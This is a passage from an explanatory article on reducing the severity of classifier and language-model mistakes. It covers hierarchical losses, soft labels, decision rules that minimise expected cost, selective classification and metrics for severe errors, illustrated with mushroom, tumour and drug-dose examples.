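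"Making Better Mistakes" (Bertinetto et al., 2020) reported that classifiers had become far more accurate over the years while the mix of mild and severe mistakes had hardly changed, and presented this as a sign that the field had neglected severity. But if the mix stays the same and the total falls, the number of severe mistakes falls too, so gains in accuracy had already made classifiers safer.

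Bertinetto and colleagues proposed two changes to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability that the classifier gives to the right class. The first, hierarchical cross-entropy, splits that probability into steps down the tree, such as the probability that the object is a dog given that it is an animal, and weights the steps differently:

$$L = -\sum_{l} e^{-\alpha h_l}\,\log p(C_l \mid C_{l+1})$$

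C₀ is the right class, each C_{l+1} is the next broader group, and h_l is the depth of C_l in the tree. The larger α is, the less the loss depends on the fine distinctions at the bottom. The second change, soft labels, gives related classes a share of the credit. If C is the right class, the classifier learns to give class A the probability

$$y_A = \frac{e^{-\beta\, d(A,\,C)}}{\sum_B e^{-\beta\, d(B,\,C)}}$$

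where d is the distance in the tree. Smaller values of β give more credit to wrong but related classes.

The table shows some of the results for 608 classes from ImageNet, a large photo collection, and for 1,010 species of plants, animals and other organisms. "Strong" and "mild" refer to how far the setting departs from ordinary training. The last column is the average severity over all answers, with correct ones counted as zero, so it equals the share of answers that are wrong times the average severity per mistake.

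| Images | Loss | Mistakes | Severity per mistake | Severity per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| ImageNet | Hierarchical cross-entropy, strong | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| ImageNet | Soft labels, strong | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| Species | Ordinary | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| Species | Soft labels, strong | 55.5% | 2.10 | 1.16 |
| Species | Soft labels, mild | 44.0% | 2.35 | 1.03 |

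The strong settings made the average mistake less severe, but they added so many mistakes that the total severity rose. The mild setting on species did better, making mistakes slightly less severe without increasing their number.

Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, counted the mistakes at each level of severity. Under strong settings of both losses, the number of severe mistakes stayed about the same, and most of the change came from additional mild ones. They also gave the general condition for the flaw. If a model makes m mistakes with a total severity of D, then n more mistakes with a total severity of d lower the average whenever

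$$\frac{d}{n} < \frac{D}{m}$$

The small gain from the mild setting also disappeared when Karthik and colleagues trained all the models on larger images, which improved the ordinary classifier as well. On the species images, the ordinary classifier's average severity was 0.96 per image, against 0.98 for mild soft labels.

Another result casts doubt on whether these losses would work for drug doses. When Bertinetto and colleagues randomly shuffled the classes in the tree, their methods did much worse at reducing severity. Classes that are close together in a real tree tend to look alike, so a classifier already confuses them easily. Harm doesn't follow resemblance as neatly, for doses or for mushrooms. The deadly death cap and the edible Caesar's mushroom belong to the same genus, so in a biological tree, confusing them would be one of the mildest possible mistakes.

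### Applying the costs to the answer

Karthik and colleagues proposed leaving severity out of training altogether. A developer would train the classifier only to estimate probabilities accurately, then choose the answer k with the lowest expected cost:

$$\hat k = \arg\min_k \sum_j C_{kj}\; p(j \mid x)$$

Here p(j | x) is the probability that j is the right answer for input x, and C_kj is the penalty for answering k when the right answer is j. The rule is decades old, and Karthik and colleagues don't claim to have invented it.

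If a model's probabilities are accurate, choosing the answer with the lowest expected penalty gives the lowest average penalty of any method. The penalties aren't used in training, so GRPO can't cancel them, and a penalty of 599 counts as exactly 599. A hospital and a newspaper could use the same model with different penalties, and either could change its penalties without retraining the model.

Suppose a classifier is given a photograph of a mushroom and assigns a 70 percent probability to Caesar's mushroom, 20 percent to the field mushroom, which is also edible, and 10 percent to the death cap. One set of penalties reflects danger, with 25 for calling a death cap edible and 1 for any other mistake. Another reflects biological distance, with 1 for confusing two species in the same genus and 3 for confusing two that share only an order.

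| Answer | Probability | Expected cost, danger | Expected cost, biological distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar's mushroom | 70% | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 2.7 | 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7 |
| Field mushroom | 20% | 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.2 | 0.7 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 |
| Death cap | 10% | 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.3 |

If the penalties reflect danger, the best answer is "death cap", even though it is probably wrong. A forager who mistakenly believes that answer only loses a meal. If the penalties reflect biological distance instead, the best answer is the most probable one.

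Karthik and colleagues prove that, when penalties are tree distances, the rule always keeps the top answer if its probability is above 50 percent. Suppose the smallest group containing that answer and some alternative has height h. Switching to the alternative adds h to the penalty whenever the top answer was right and saves at most h whenever it was wrong, so switching can't lower the expected penalty if the top answer is right more than half the time. Image classifiers are often that confident, so in their experiments the rule seldom changed the top answer and reduced the severity of errors only marginally. The theorem doesn't apply to penalties based on danger, so the rule could probably do more with those than it did in these experiments.

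The rule improved lists of suggestions much more than it improved the top answer. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (Garg, Sani and Anand, 2022) later applied the rule to an ordinary classifier and tested it on the species images. The average distance between the right class and the 20 top-ranked classes fell from 3.25 to 1.86, while the severity of the top answer fell only from 0.87 to 0.85 per image. The rule would therefore help a botanist browsing suggestions more than a nurse who asks for a dose and gets one answer.

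The rule depends on accurate probabilities. If the classifier wrongly gave the death cap a probability of 1 percent and Caesar's mushroom 79 percent, the expected cost of answering "Caesar's mushroom" would drop to 0.45, and that would become the rule's answer. Training on severity can make the probabilities less accurate. Karthik and colleagues measured the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy on the ImageNet classes. The gap was 1.6 percentage points after ordinary training and 57 after training with strong soft labels, which a standard correction reduced to 11. Some of that gap is intentional, because soft labels teach the classifier to give probability to wrong classes, but the resulting probabilities are of little use for calculating expected costs.

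### Later attempts

Garg and colleagues showed that training can make mistakes less severe without making them more frequent. Their classifier makes a prediction at every level of the tree and is trained to make these predictions consistent. If the detailed level gives 40 percent to "spaniel", 30 percent to "poodle" and nothing to other breeds, the level above should give 70 percent to "dog". This method and ordinary training both misclassified 36.4 percent of the species images, but the average severity per mistake fell from 2.39 with ordinary training to 2.28 with this method. On a smaller set of 100 everyday classes, it fell from 2.35 to 2.24, again without more mistakes. On the ImageNet classes, the average severity barely changed.

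A drop of about 5 percent is small, but extra mild mistakes can't explain it. *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification* (2023) found that every other earlier method in its comparison made milder mistakes but lost accuracy. The expected-cost rule can also add to the reduction from training. On the species images, the rule alone reduced total severity by 2 percent, and adding it to Garg and colleagues' method brought the reduction to 5.7 percent.

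Garg and colleagues also criticize the average severity per image, the measure Karthik and colleagues preferred. It falls whenever a model makes fewer mistakes of any kind, so a model could lower it by fixing only mild ones. Garg and colleagues recommend checking that total severity falls while the number of mistakes doesn't rise. Even this check wouldn't show whether the worst mistakes had become rarer, since moderate ones could account for the whole improvement.

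Counting dangerous errors directly is more informative. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, use a second program to find and correct a trained classifier's most suspicious predictions. This reduced dangerous errors by 34.1 percent on images of skin lesions and by 12.6 percent on prostate tissue. They define dangerous errors as those a person would be unlikely to make, which is questionable because a doctor can also mistake a malignant mole for a harmless one, and the patient is harmed just as much.

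A classifier can also avoid a severe mistake by giving a less specific answer. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 33 percent to each of three malignant types of brain tumour. No type is probable enough to report, but the model can report "malignant" with 99 percent confidence, which is what the patient's doctors most urgently need to know. A model that splits its probability between 480 and 520 mg could likewise give the range, provided every dose in it is safe.

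### Expected costs and language models

Language models can use the expected-cost rule most easily when there are only two choices. Acting is then worthwhile if the probability p of the event is high enough:

$$p \ge \frac{c_{\text{false alarm}}}{c_{\text{false alarm}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who may drop out. If the penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, the university should offer support whenever the risk of dropout is above 9 percent.

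They tested six small models on 200 such cases from finance, medicine, education and other fields. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. The stated probabilities also shifted when the prompt mentioned costs, even though the evidence was the same. After training on worked calculations, three of the models misapplied the costs less than 2 percent of the time on familiar kinds of problem. But when asked to reason step by step on unfamiliar kinds, three models did worse than before training.

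A developer could avoid some of these failures by asking for the probability before mentioning the costs and letting an ordinary program do the arithmetic. That wouldn't make the probability accurate, and Yamin and colleagues didn't test whether it was. The costs also have to be in the prompt. When the researchers removed one cost, both or neither, the untrained models, again answering without reasoning, correctly identified what, if anything, was missing only 11 to 43 percent of the time.

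A model can also be allowed to abstain. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) considers a range of plausible probabilities that an answer is right and uses the lowest to weigh the value of a right answer against the penalty for a wrong one. When the penalty was half as large as the value, a Llama model answered 54 percent of a set of conversational questions, with 93 percent accuracy. When the penalty was four times as large, it answered only 16 percent, all correctly. Changing the penalty required no retraining, but the method treats all wrong answers alike.

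Free text is harder because nobody can list every possible answer, or say how serious it would be to confuse each pair. Developers therefore sample several outputs and choose the one with the best average score against the others, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. According to *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025), this score usually measures how similar two sentences are. Similarity is a poor guide to severity, because a misplaced zero can be dangerous even though it barely changes the sentence.

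Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, get around part of this problem by converting each output into something simpler, such as a set of items. For questions with several right answers, they sample 20 outputs and keep each item that appears in at least half of them. They note that there is no practical way to combine raw text like this. With a small Gemma model, the combined answers had an average of 0.73 missing or extra items, compared with 0.84 when they used the same measure to pick the best single output. The gains were largest when the sampled outputs disagreed.

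The cutoff of one half assumes that a missing item is as bad as an extra one. If a nurse asks which drugs interact dangerously with a prescription, the penalty might be 25 for a missed interaction and 1 for a false warning. By the formula for two choices, the model should mention any interaction with a probability above 1/26, or about 4 percent, so appearing in one of 20 sampled outputs would be enough. But an interaction that the model mentions in only 1 percent of its outputs would be missing from 82 percent of samples of that size. The samples are therefore least reliable for the rare dangers that most affect the expected penalty.

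Some answers, such as advice to a student, can't be reduced to a list. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, sampled 32 replies from a mathematics tutor and had a language model score each one under several possible teaching strategies. They weighted the scores by how likely each strategy was to be right. A separate model gave the chosen replies an average reward of 0.892, compared with 0.858 for replies from ordinary sampling.

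A more cautious version chose the reply with the best score under its least favourable strategy, and the reward fell to 0.809. The plausible strategies often included giving away the solution and making a generic remark. These scored worst, so the method tended to choose replies that suited them. Planning for the worst case only makes sense with a good list of cases, which is difficult to write for open-ended advice.

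### What to measure

Developers can check the result in the same way whether they apply the penalties during training or afterwards. The most useful figures are the number of errors at each grade out of all outputs, including correct answers and refusals. Readers can then decide for themselves how many minor errors equal a severe one. Separate counts also help because severe errors can have different causes from minor ones. In ERRORQUAKE, Wang found that 71 percent of low-severity errors were failures to retrieve a fact, while fabrications made up 39 percent of high-severity errors.

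A study should also report the total penalty for each model's errors, and state the penalty for each grade, so that readers can compare a model that makes fewer minor errors with one that makes fewer severe ones. The third measure is the average severity of the worst outputs, such as the worst 1 percent, because errors in the most severe grade can still differ greatly in harm.

The table checks one prominent study for each of five ways of building severity into training.

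| Study | Training signal | Errors by grade, all outputs | Total cost | Worst outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramos and colleagues | Severity map for translation | No | No | No |
| Whitfill and Slocum | Prices for better answers | No | Partly | No |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Weighted rubrics | No | No | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | Safe-completions | Yes | No | Partly |
| Liu, Wu and colleagues | CVaR | No | No | Yes |

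Whitfill and Slocum weighted mistakes in ranking existing answers by price, but did not weight errors in what the model wrote. In the safe-completions study, the share of answers with the lowest safety rating gives only some information about the worst outputs. Liu, Wu and colleagues averaged the worst 20 percent of outputs, a group broad enough to include many ordinary failures. Ramos and colleagues reported only measures of overall quality.

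Measuring the rate of severe errors takes many more answers than measuring average quality. If training cuts the rate of recommended overdoses from 1 in 1,000 answers to 1 in 2,000, a test with 10,000 answers per model would find about 10 before training and 5 after. Such a small difference could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 answers per model, the counts would be about 100 and 50, and the improvement would be clear.
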